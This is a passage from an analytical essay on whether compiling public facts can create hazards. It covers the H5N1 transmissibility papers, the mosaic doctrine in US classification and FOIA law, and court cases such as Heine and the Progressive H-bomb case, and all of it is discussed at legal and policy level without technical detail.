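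The significance of a 1.2-point increase depends on the harm. For the $5,000 burglary, it adds about $60 in expected losses for each person who tries. If success would kill 10,000 people, it adds about 120 expected deaths for each person who tries. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the assumption that a person with the right facts has a 2% chance of success. If that chance were 50%, the same compilation would raise his overall chance from about 8% to 39%.

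The calculation favors the compilation argument in two ways. First, it assumes that errors are independent, but somebody who chooses good sources for one fact will probably choose good sources for the others. In the extreme case, where he gets either everything right or everything wrong, his chance alone is 70% rather than 17%, and the compilation raises it only to 95%. Second, the calculation assumes he can't notice a mistake. If he could tell when a fact was wrong and try once more with the same odds, he would get all five right about 62% of the time alone and 99% with the compilation. A compilation therefore adds most where errors stay hidden until the end, and where trying again is expensive.

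To illustrate the puzzle rule, suppose that four of the five facts are easy, with a probability of 0.95 each, and the fifth is hard, with a probability of 0.2. The chance of having all five is about 16%. A text that makes one of the easy facts certain raises this to about 17%, while one that raises the hard fact's probability to 0.95 raises it to 77%. If two of the facts were hard, supplying one of them in the same way would raise the chance only from about 3% to 16%. A long compilation of easy facts may therefore add less than a short note containing the hard one, and the note may add little if another hard fact is still missing.

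### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A few years after the milk dispute, American officials had to decide how to handle a finding whose components already existed in nature. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the Universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably between people. According to Lewis and colleagues, all the mutations in Fouchier's virus had been seen in natural strains of bird flu, though not all in the same strain.

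Each side could use that fact. It suggested that the virus might already be on its way to becoming contagious, in which case health agencies needed to know which changes to watch for. On the other hand, finding the mutations in nature did not reveal what they would do together. A list of every mutation ever seen in bird flu would be very long and would not show which ones mattered in combination. Fouchier's team had in effect used experiments to select and verify some of them, so this is not a pure case of compilation. It tests the narrower question of whether a combination is harmless because its parts already exist.

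The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the federal panel that Alberts had hoped would use the milk paper as a case study. In December 2011 the board advised the researchers to publish their conclusion that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals, but to leave out certain details of how. According to an article in the journal mBio, the omissions were meant "to prevent others from replicating their work", and the board had judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits of the research (*The NSABB Recommendations*, 2012).

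That advice lasted about three months. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that the scientists presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization technical meeting in February 2012, and that the WHO advised publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts. At the end of March the board met again, questioned both men and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary agreed on April 20, and both papers appeared within months.

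The board's majority of twelve and minority of six disagreed about what a reader could do with Fouchier's paper. The majority found the data "not immediately enabling" because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. The minority thought the mutations did appear to produce such a virus. The majority added that the board would have had to reconsider if the paper had contained the further information needed for a virus with both properties.

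Neither group treated the existence of the mutations in nature as decisive. The board also noted that both teams had used "well-known techniques", which it took as a reason to expect more such experiments and to write guidelines for them. Someone using the already-public defense would have found the same observation reassuring.

The board's members disagreed about the benefits too. Most thought that knowing the mutations could improve bird flu monitoring and help officials choose vaccines. The minority answered that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that watching for the laboratory mutations could distract health workers from more important ones.

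The dispute gives the compilation argument only partial support. It shows that a panel of experts thought a combination could be hazardous when its parts were not, but their opinion is not a measurement of the risk. The board also had other reasons for changing its mind, including a fear that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them. Eighteen people who had read the same manuscripts and questioned the scientists still disagreed about whether the paper would help somebody make a dangerous virus.

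### Every review article is a compilation

An obvious objection is that this argument also counts against review articles, which select the important findings in a field, discard the unreliable ones, put the rest in order and explain them to people who work on something else. Textbooks and medical guidelines do the same, and doctors rely on them because nobody has time to read all the original papers. If skilful compilation makes public facts dangerous, the best reviews should be the most suspect, and a rule against them would damage medicine far more than it hindered any attacker.

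The computer scientists faced a similar objection. Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that every database is in some sense an aggregation, and that information becomes more valuable when people gather it and show how its parts relate. They report that some researchers considered it "fundamentally unsound" to classify a large collection at a higher level than the items in it.

The American Army, for example, leaves information about each of its units unclassified but classifies the whole list. Ashby and colleagues found it difficult to get anyone to say how many units a person could list before the list became secret. Even if the Army hid its combat units, a clever reader could perhaps estimate its fighting strength from its communications units. But the Army could not classify the information about every unit, because it needed that information for its daily work.

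The compilation argument does not need a limit on the number of facts. In the telephone book example, Ashby and colleagues say that an agency must understand what it is trying to protect, such as the size of its staff or the names of people with special skills, before it can tell whether a given list gives the secret away. In biology, the corresponding step is to estimate how much a text adds to the risk from a particular reader. A review of how hospitals treat a disease may gather hundreds of facts without raising that risk. A much shorter text could raise it by supplying the hardest missing piece, even if every fact in it is public.

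This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to judge each text, usually with less information than the NSABB had. Lewis and colleagues advise more caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, since underestimating a hazard can have far worse consequences than overestimating it. If editors applied that advice to every review whose uses they could not fully foresee, they would reject a lot of harmless work. Crawford and colleagues complain that people already end conversations about biological risk for fear of information hazards, even when the information is available elsewhere, and often can't explain why without creating the hazard they fear. The discussion may then move to places where nobody is careful. Lewis and colleagues also say that information which clarifies how serious a hazard is can be very valuable, and a good review is a common way to produce it.

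## Compilations of unclassified facts in American secrecy law

For decades, American officials have had to decide when a set of harmless-looking facts reveals too much to release, and judges have reviewed some of those decisions. The cases mostly concern weapons and spying, so none settles whether a biology review is dangerous. But they show how the government defends the compilation argument in court, where it has to explain what a collection would reveal.

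### The records law and the compilation clause

Under the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, any person, American or foreign, can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must hand them over unless they fall under one of nine exemptions. The first exemption protects national security information that officials have classified under rules the president sets by executive order. Officials must have properly classified the information. It is not enough that they could have done so, according to the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*.

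The current rules are in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). President Trump kept the order in his first term, and it still appeared to be in force in September 2026, when Lauren Harper linked to it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. She complained there that executive order governs classification "almost exclusively".

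Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification and must not be "otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

An agency can't classify a collection of harmless items merely because it is large. An official has to be able to identify a connection that appears only when the items are combined. An intelligence agency's telephone book probably qualifies, since no single entry shows how many people work in each division. A folder of public articles that saves a spy research time does not qualify if the articles reveal nothing more together than they do separately.

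The first test incorporates the order's other requirements for classification. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it, and its subject must be on a list that includes weapons of mass destruction and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official should not classify the information. The official may not classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security, or classify anything to prevent embarrassment.

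The two-part clause dates from President Clinton's 1995 order. President Reagan's looser 1982 order let officials consider whether information could do damage "in the context of other information". The five decisions that lawyers usually cite for the mosaic doctrine all predate the 1995 wording, so the judges were applying vaguer rules or different laws.

### Five decisions, 1972 to 1987

The first of them, *United States v. Marchetti*, arose from a planned book rather than a records request. Victor Marchetti had resigned from the CIA in 1969 and intended to write about the agency. In 1972 the government cited the secrecy agreement he had signed as an employee and asked the courts to make him submit his writing for review before publication. A federal appeals court agreed, but only for classified information that was not already public. It refused to enforce any promise of silence about unclassified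 information, because doing so would violate his right to free speech.

The mosaic idea came in when the court explained why judges should not check whether each item deserved its classification. An item that seems trivial to an outsider, it reasoned, may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context, and judges are badly placed to learn the context. This is really two claims. One is that facts gain significance in combination, and the other is that only insiders can tell which combinations matter. Most of the later quarrel is about the second. (Marchetti's book came out in 1974, with blank spaces where the CIA's deletions had been.)

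The mosaic metaphor comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued three communications companies and officials of five government agencies, alleging violations of their rights. They wanted the National Security Agency to say whether it had intercepted their messages abroad. The government replied that even a yes or no would expose state secrets, because foreign governments could use the answers to work out which channels the agency was watching. The court agreed, comparing modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

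The trial judge in *Halkin* had accepted a version of the already-public defense for one of the two surveillance programs, because he thought congressional investigators had revealed so much about it that answering the plaintiffs could do no further harm. The appeals court disagreed, since knowing that a program existed doesn't tell anyone whose messages it intercepted, and the plaintiffs wanted the names. That reasoning seems sound, but it left people who might have been spied on illegally with no way to prove it.

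*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) was a true compilation case. The requester wanted ratings of the Army's major combat units, and the Army said that together they could reveal its overall military capability, even if the separate ratings were not all classified. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982), a trial judge ordered disclosure, but the appeals court reversed and said that such agency statements deserve "the utmost deference".

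The requester also argued that people could get around the restriction, presumably by obtaining the ratings a few at a time. The court was unconvinced, partly because the Army had sworn that it would quickly detect anyone who tried. Such detection works only where one organization handles every request, as does the counting by the database that tracked how many entries each user had seen.

The Supreme Court took up the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had asked who carried out the research for MKULTRA, a secret CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s that sought chemical, biological and radiological means of controlling human behavior. The CIA named the institutions that consented to disclosure but withheld the names of the others and of all individual researchers, citing a law that required its director to protect intelligence sources. The Court held that the researchers were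 intelligence sources. It also let the director withhold innocuous information, such as the name of a university, if it might help an observer identify a source.

In *Sims*, the justices had in mind a foreign intelligence service, whose staff collect public information for a living and are expert at drawing conclusions from it. The effort of searching hardly matters to such a service, which will find the scattered public facts sooner or later and lacks only the ones the government still holds. Critics of chatbot answers usually worry about someone much less capable, who could not have found or understood the facts at all. *Sims* therefore supports the claim that facts can combine to reveal a secret, but gives much less support to the claim that a tidy summary of public facts helps an amateur.

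### A bibliography of defense research

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization, made the request that most resembles a scientific review. It asked for the Technical Abstract Bulletins, biweekly lists of research reports written for the Defense Department. *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense through Defense Logistics Agency* (Becker, 1987) describes the bulletins as listing classified and restricted reports by title, author and subject, sometimes with a summary, and as coming with eight indexes. No entry contained classified information, and the bulletins omitted top-secret reports.

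The department argued that someone who read all the entries could infer where American weapons research was heading. AFSC answered that a project stops appearing both when it nears success and when the department gives up on it. The department replied that the disappearance would show foreign spies where to look. AFSC objected that spies could not tell whether a missing project had succeeded or failed. Judge Becker was not satisfied, since a hostile country would know that one or the other had happened and could concentrate on the missing projects.

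How much a spy could learn this way depends on how often projects disappear from the bulletins for reasons other than success, which is a question of fact. To take invented numbers, suppose the bulletins list 1,000 projects and 100 disappear within a year, 20 because they succeeded and 80 because the department dropped them. A spy who investigates one of the original 1,000 at random has a 2% chance of finding a success. If he picks from the 100 that disappeared, his chance is 20%. He still can't be sure about any one project, but his search is ten times more efficient. If 900 projects had disappeared and the same 20 had succeeded, his chance would be about 2.2%, barely better than picking from the full list.

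AFSC also asked for the unclassified titles by themselves, because agencies normally have to release whatever they can safely separate from the rest. Becker rejected this too. Every item in a compilation is harmless alone, so requiring agencies to release each harmless item would defeat the compilation theory.

Even so, the department did not win outright. Becker accepted the compilation theory and a good deal of deference to the department, but he still wanted to know what was in the compilation. AFSC's expert had looked at four bulletins and thought that very few entries had summaries, while an expert for the department appeared to put the share at 74% for 1983. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to resolve such disputes. Becker also noted that neither side had explored the different ways a compilation can do harm, and he began a list himself, starting with the possibility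 that the order in which documents were written reveals something.

A more recent case went further, because the government had not written the documents at issue. In 2017 a trial court let the Justice Department withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal texts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge found it reasonable that they could reveal something "not evident from looking at the documents in isolation". Any subscriber could presumably have read the same texts, but would not have known which ones government lawyers had thought worth printing. This is very close to Bostrom's attention hazard, since the sensitive part is the selection.

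Judges have been stricter with the government when it invokes privacy. In April 1982 a trial court let the Navy withhold records of how much of each prescription drug it had supplied to the office that treats members of Congress. The records named no patients, but the court thought a drug could be "the missing link" for someone who already knew something about a member's health. The appeals court disagreed the following year, ruling that a mere possibility of identifying a patient did not justify withholding the records.

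### When the government has already released the fact

An agency can lose the right to withhold a fact by disclosing it. The usual test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA*, a 1990 appeals court decision. The requester must point to an earlier disclosure that matches the information requested, is at least as specific, and was made by the government officially and on the record. If the requester can do this, the agency must release the information.

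Under Obama's order, classified information stays classified after an unauthorized disclosure of the same or similar information, so a fact may be widely reported in newspapers and still be an official secret. The rule makes sense because an official who repeats a leaked fact also confirms it. A foreign reader may have seen several conflicting reports, and the official, who is in a position to know, tells him which one is right. The official thereby does the verifying for him, which is one of the four parts of search cost.

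The law's treatment of the already-public defense in leak cases depends on officials knowing things that outsiders cannot check. A biologist who repeats a published result has no such inside knowledge, and another laboratory can test the result. An expert review that tells readers which of several conflicting papers to believe is a closer parallel, because the reviewer's judgment may be more useful to them than any of the papers.

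The order also limits attempts to take information back. An agency that has properly declassified and released information may reclassify it only if, among other conditions, the agency can reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention" to it. Presidents and their lawyers evidently recognized that trying to withhold information can draw attention to it, as happened to HHS with the milk paper.

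### More claims after 2001, and very few defeats

For years, hardly anyone outside secrecy law paid attention to the mosaic theory. David Pozen, then a student at Yale, wrote the first detailed study of it for the Yale Law Journal in 2005. According to his abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, agencies began using the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen considered it "essentially valid" but objected that agencies used it to make claims nobody could disprove, which invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine those claims more closely than precedent required.

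In an interview with WNYC Studios that year, Pozen said the reasoning has no natural limit, since almost any fact might become more dangerous next to some other fact. His worst example was *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002). After the attacks, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public without considering them one by one, arguing that terrorists might piece together what they heard. The appeals court upheld the closures in an opinion by Becker, the judge who had ruled on the defense bulletins. In paraphrasing the government's case, the court described itself as unable to see the mosaic. Pozen called that "kind of crazy", because he saw no reason why judges should be less able to see it than anyone else.

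Another appeals court had decided the opposite weeks earlier, in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*. That court observed that the government could use the same argument to close any public hearing completely, including criminal trials. Neither court had evidence that a terrorist had ever assembled such a picture from deportation hearings, so the different results probably had more to do with how much each court trusted the government.

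Among records cases, Pozen knew of only one in which the government had made a mosaic claim and lost. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on searches that the FBI had carried out without immediately telling the target. The government said adversaries could study the numbers and adjust. The court analyzed the claim itself, found it too weak and ordered the release. Pozen thought other judges could learn from this. He added that the government nearly always wins national security cases, so its success with mosaic claims doesn't show that judges find them especially persuasive.

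Congress intended judges to defer less to agencies. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the merits of a classification that followed proper procedures. In 1974 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act so that they could decide such questions afresh and read the documents in private. Yet by 2009 the leading appeals court was asking for "little proof or explanation" beyond a plausible assertion that the information was properly classified, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 1*, an earlier edition of its guide. The law professor Margaret Kwoka concluded that courts routinely defer to agencies despite the clear instruction from Congress, as summarized in Public Citizen's *Margaret Kwoka’s new article on the Freedom of Information Act*.

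Others have worried about how widely agencies use the theory. Charles Davis, who studied government secrecy at the University of Missouri, told Defense Media Network that a growing range of agencies used it to keep information from the public. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for power to withhold a broad category called controlled unclassified information, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. If Congress agrees, officials may have less need to show that a set of unclassified records reveals more together than the records do separately.

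### The reply that judges cannot see the whole picture

The government's answer to Pozen is that an intelligence agency sees thousands of records, while a judge sees only one. The agency may know that a harmless-looking figure about fuel deliveries is the final piece of information an adversary needs to locate a base, but it can't explain this in open court without revealing the base's location. Courts have found this argument convincing since *Marchetti*. They also accept that any prediction of harm is partly speculative, and that a judge who demanded proof of actual harm would be "overstepping".

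There is good reason to think agencies understand the risks of compilation. In November 2005 American intelligence officials opened a center to gather freely available information from abroad, down to slogans on T-shirts, so they clearly believed that such pieces reveal more when combined. The FBI had studied the danger to its own records much earlier. In a 2019 opinion, Judge Williams recalled that the bureau's director had described a test called "Operation Mosaic" in a 1982 article about what could be done with seemingly innocuous information released under the Act.

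But an agency's expertise is a reason to listen to a particular claim, not to accept every claim of that type. Pozen agreed that courts should defer, and objected only when they stopped reviewing altogether. A judge who can read secret explanations in private can at least ask which other facts the adversary supposedly has, and what the adversary would learn by adding this one. The judge in *Gerstein* asked something like this and found no good answer. An agency that can't answer even in private can't use its inability to explain itself in public as an excuse.

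In *The Mosaic Theory*, the civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) accepted without argument that insignificant facts can become significant in combination. He thought the theory became controversial when the government used it to justify withholding records, silencing citizens, or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep to themselves. Justifying any of these actions requires showing that the particular combination of facts would help a particular adversary, and that preventing this justifies the harm the action would do. People who cite the mosaic doctrine often supply only the undisputed general claim.

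Citizens can also use the theory against the government. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported a version of it that judges surveillance by how long it lasts and how much it gathers. A police officer who sees a car pass once learns almost nothing about the driver, but a month of sightings may show where the driver worships and whom he visits. Agencies fear the same kind of inference from their own records, but here it is a reason to restrain the government.

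### Artificial intelligence and released records

In a 2026 graduate thesis, Melanie Simmons, a statistician at U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, applied this argument to AI searches of records that agencies have already released. According to Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, she argued that AI can combine apparently unrelated details from many disclosures to reveal something sensitive. Requesters don't have to state their purpose, so a person could submit large or carefully chosen requests over time and put the answers together, and the officials who approved each release might not notice.

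The two accounts of her thesis differ on whether this is already happening. Seldon writes that someone could "potentially" rebuild sensitive law-enforcement data in this way. The summary of her presentation (Simmons, in *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*) describes sophisticated actors as already exploiting the system to reconstruct such databases. Neither account identifies a reconstructed database or compares an AI system with a patient human analyst. She works for an agency that receives these requests, which gives her useful experience and perhaps some sympathy for withholding.

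Still, her mechanism is plausible, and it changes the argument in *Sims*. The justices imagined a foreign service with trained analysts. If software can do part of the analysts' work, more readers can assemble a mosaic, and the old cases become more relevant to worries about amateurs. But agencies could say this about every record they hold, which would make it even harder to restrict an argument that Pozen already thought had no limit.

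Simmons recommends that agencies use AI to assess the risks of a disclosure before making it, which suggests a possible way to test mosaic claims. An agency could give a system the records it has already released and see whether the system can work out the secret, then add the record in question and try again. If the system succeeds only with the new record, a judge would have evidence for the agency's claim beyond a plausible assertion. If it succeeds without the record, withholding it protects very little. If it fails both times, the result would prove less, because an adversary may have better tools or other facts, but even a limited test would address Pozen's objection that nobody could test mosaic claims at all. The FBI had tried something similar in Operation Mosaic, long before language models existed.

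### What the two conditions would ask of a biology review

Suppose a critic calls a review article about a dangerous disease hazardous, although every fact in it comes from a published paper. To meet the second condition of section 1.7(e), the critic would have to name a relationship that the review reveals and show that none of the cited papers states it. Swanson's connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease would have met this condition. A review that only lists known results in a sensible order would not, however much reading it saved.

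A compiler can check, translate and order facts without revealing a new relationship, so a rule that requires one leaves out much of what the compilation argument is about. Selection is a harder case. The Westlaw printouts revealed something because the government had chosen them, and an expert's choice of forty papers out of ten thousand also shows what the expert thinks is important. Whether that counts as an "association" is debatable, and a critic who relied on it would have to explain why ordinary reading lists are safe.

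The condition is also too easy for the critic to meet because, read literally, it compares the whole only with the items in the collection. The review would meet it by revealing a relationship that its own sources do not, even if a textbook it doesn't cite has stated that relationship for twenty years. To show added risk, the critic would also have to check the rest of the literature and consider whether the readers he fears would have found that textbook.

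Under the first condition, the damage must be describable, and "This could help a terrorist" hardly describes it. The critic would need to say what kind of person could now do what, and why disclosure could reasonably be expected to lead to harm. Because basic research is protected, he would also have to show a clear link to national security, which is easier for a paper on a known weapon than for one on how viruses enter cells. Harper considers "damage to the national security" so vague that Congress should have officials define it strictly.

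An agency can explain the relationship to a judge in private, but a critic of a published review who meets both conditions usually has to make his case in public. A convincing explanation there would reveal the relationship to everyone who had missed it. If he doesn't disclose it, readers have no more reason to believe him than Pozen had for believing the government.

The clause does not apply to most biology reviews. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies and the records they hold, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Freedom of Information Act*. The order comes closest to academic science in its rules for contractors and grant holders, who must protect anything they produce that they believe needs classification and send it to the responsible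 agency, which has 30 days to decide. A professor who reviews published papers without government involvement has no such duty and, unlike Marchetti, has signed no secrecy agreement. To stop such an author, the government needs some other law, as it did when it took the magazine *The Progressive* to court in 1979.

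## Private citizens taken to court for compiling public facts

Unlike Victor Marchetti, who had promised the CIA that he would keep its secrets, most people who compile published facts have promised the government nothing. Officials who want to stop or punish them therefore need a law that applies to everyone. Courts have disagreed about whether compiling facts that others have already published can break such a law.

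### Reports on American aircraft

In May 1940 a naturalized American named Heine returned to the United States from Europe, where he had managed car plants for Ford. Volkswagen had asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aviation industries. Over the next few months he mailed reports on aircraft to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding to Germany, apparently to escape detection. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Heine* (1945), he took his material from magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers, talks with a few people who knew the industry, and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. He condensed it into an account of which planes American factories were making, where, and with how many workers.

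A jury convicted him on two counts of conspiracy. The first was conspiring to break the espionage law, which forbade sending foreigners information "relating to the national defense" with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The second was conspiring to act for a foreign government without registering as its agent.

Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, reversed the espionage conviction. He noted that the law's words about advantage to a foreign nation covered friendly countries as well as enemies, in peace as well as war. Since almost everything contributes to a modern war, a literal reading would make it a crime to send a French citizen a railway map, or an account of the latest discoveries in antisepsis or animal breeding. Hand refused to believe that Congress had meant this. Even if the law covered only military goods,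 everyone agreed that people could pass on what the armed services had published, and he saw no rational difference between published information and information the services had never thought it necessary to withhold. He also reasoned that Heine could lawfully send his reports abroad if he could lawfully publish them at home.

Hand understood that Heine had saved his readers work by compiling information that was open to anyone willing to "take the pains to find, sift and collate it". But he held that Congress had aimed the law at the substance of the information, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use". Condensing and arranging facts that were already public therefore could not be the forbidden advantage.

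The judge thought the reports were obviously meant for the German government, since Volkswagen had never made aircraft, and he did not say they were harmless. He upheld Heine's conviction for acting as an unregistered agent, though Heine had already served that sentence. The government could therefore punish Heine for secretly working for Germany, but not for compiling the reports.

Hand's argument depends on treating official silence as consent. That was reasonable for military aircraft, because the armed services bought the planes and could ask the makers to keep quiet. It is less convincing for biology, where no official reads most papers before they appear. If the government has never objected to a paper about a virus, the most likely explanation is that nobody in government considered the question.

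### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government tried to stop a compilation before publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find the same information. At the end of February an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy to have its technical accuracy checked. Officials replied that a significant part of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite that part.

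According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the government's lawyers he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily have uncovered perhaps the country's most important secret. If Morland could do it, presumably a foreign government could too. The lawyers answered that one man's success did not make the information available to everyone. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government went to court.

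Unlike the ordinary classification rules, the Atomic Energy Act can cover a private citizen's own deductions. It restricts "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it, and the definition does not require the government to have produced the data.

The government said that Morland's article contained a core of information nobody had published. It also made a very strong form of the compilation argument, claiming a right to censor even public-domain information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the nation, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Its lawyers urged the judge to compare the practical effect of earlier disclosures with that of the new article, which is close to asking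 about counterfactual availability.

Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a full trial, on March 26. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had also said, in a sworn statement for the government, that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren added that even if some of the information was public, he had to consider the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions or guess correctly.

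Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and a group of resourceful scientists. He worried that a medium-sized country that already had some of these could use the article to avoid blind alleys. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year.

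He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one, although the magazine called the information relatively easy to obtain. This is weaker evidence against the magazine's claim than it looks, because other countries may have lacked the industry that Warren himself considered indispensable, or may not have wanted the weapon.

Warren seems to have decided the case by comparing the harm each possible mistake could do. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, which a later court could restore, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He thought little would be lost by stopping it, since people could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

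This reasoning leaves out how much publication would raise the chance of war. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. If the article raised the chance of one by one in a million, it would add 1,000 expected deaths, and most people would probably accept some censorship to prevent them. An increase of one in a trillion would add a thousandth of an expected death. Warren found that publication could materially speed up some countries' weapons programs, but he did not estimate the increase in the chance of war. Without an estimate, the same argument would justify banning almost any text about a sufficiently terrible weapon, including many texts on microbiology.

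Biology came up in the case when the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that other technologies could cause similar disputes. Its example was recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The Federation said that research on it might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The Federation also suggested settling out of court, so before issuing the injunction, Warren gave the two sides a few hours to accept a panel of mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, to negotiate the deletions. The two sides did not agree to mediation.

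### Secrets on an open library shelf

By June the magazine had new evidence. Officials had declassified two government reports on weapons by mistake, and the reports had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory, for several years. Both sides agreed that one report contained all the concepts that the government called the essential secret. Newspapers and other magazines had meanwhile printed guesses about the secret. The magazine argued that the secret was already public and asked Warren to lift the injunction.

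He refused. In a second ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he held that the mistake had not, as a matter of law, moved the reports into the public domain. Officials had removed them after discovering the error, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. The ruling has little bearing on risk, because anyone who had copied the reports would still have the copies, whatever their legal status, though it may be a sensible rule about who should bear the consequences of a clerical error.

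Warren was more persuasive about the newspaper articles. He saw a "distinct and marked difference" between specifying the key concepts and mentioning many that might or might not matter. With an accurate account, readers don't have to work out for themselves which published guesses are right.

However, by suing and filing Bethe's statement, the government also confirmed to everyone that Morland had got important things right. An editor had asked the Department of Energy in February whether the article was accurate. If officials had said nothing, foreign readers would have had one more unverified theory by a freelance writer.

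No higher court decided who was right. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the government abandoned the case after, among other events, other newspapers published the information. On October 1, 1979, the Seventh Circuit disposed of the appeal in one word, "Dismissed" (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

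Warren and Hand interpreted very similar words, since the Atomic Energy Act also refers to an "advantage" for a foreign nation. Hand thought this advantage could not come from arranging public facts, while Warren thought it could come from the time a good account saves. Warren did not mention *Heine* in either ruling. The two judges did not strictly contradict each other, though, because Warren also found that one concept had never appeared in the public literature. If he was right, Morland, like Swanson with fish oil, had reached a conclusion that none of his sources stated. The government would have a harder case against a text that only collects and orders published statements, and Warren never had to decide such a case.

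### The same blueprint in different hands

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information if the distributor intended it to be used for a crime or knew it probably would be. The Senate approved the idea twice, but each time House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final bill. The first time, they asked the Attorney General for a study instead.

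The resulting report from the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone could easily get such instructions. A cursory search of one large library turned up at least 50 publications, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Some came from the underground press, but others were manuals for soldiers, farmers and engineers. The evidence that criminals had relied on them was mostly circumstantial. Investigators had repeatedly found manuals in bomb makers' homes, which shows that the bomb makers were interested in instructions, but not that they would have failed without them.

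The department's lawyers concluded that Congress could not simply ban such texts. Under the First Amendment, the government can punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information only in rare cases, through a narrowly drawn measure that protects an interest of the highest order. When similar information is widely available, banning one more copy can hardly protect that interest. Congress would never ban encyclopedias and government manuals that discuss explosives, so it could not ban other publications with the same content. For general publication, the already-public defense is therefore close to a constitutional rule, even if the author can foresee that some unknown reader will misuse the text.

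The lawyers reached the opposite conclusion about a person who helps a particular criminal. In their example, an architecture professor can legally show students the blueprint of a bank. But if someone gives robbers the same blueprint to help them, and they rob the bank, he is their accomplice, even if he copied it from a textbook or a newspaper. It makes no difference that the blueprint is public, because the law punishes him for taking part in the robbery.

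However, a person can normally be convicted as an accomplice only if the crime was completed, and federal law had no general offence of trying to help someone who never carried out the plan. The report recommended closing that gap. Feinstein reintroduced her proposal in June 1997 and told the Senate that the department agreed with her (U.S. Senate, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, 1997).

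Congress eventually passed the measure as 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it covers anyone who teaches others to make or use explosives, bombs and similar devices, or weapons of mass destruction, and anyone who passes on instructions for doing so. Weapons of mass destruction include biological weapons. The offender must either intend that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence or know that the particular recipient intends to do so. The second condition is narrower than Feinstein's first draft, under which a distributor could have been guilty for knowing that criminal use was likely.

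The hardest case for this approach is an author who publishes to the public in the hope that a stranger will commit a crime. The department thought Congress could probably punish this, but admitted that intent would be hard to prove. Almost any publisher can say he was writing for novelists, police officers or curious readers.

### Collecting as a crime in Britain

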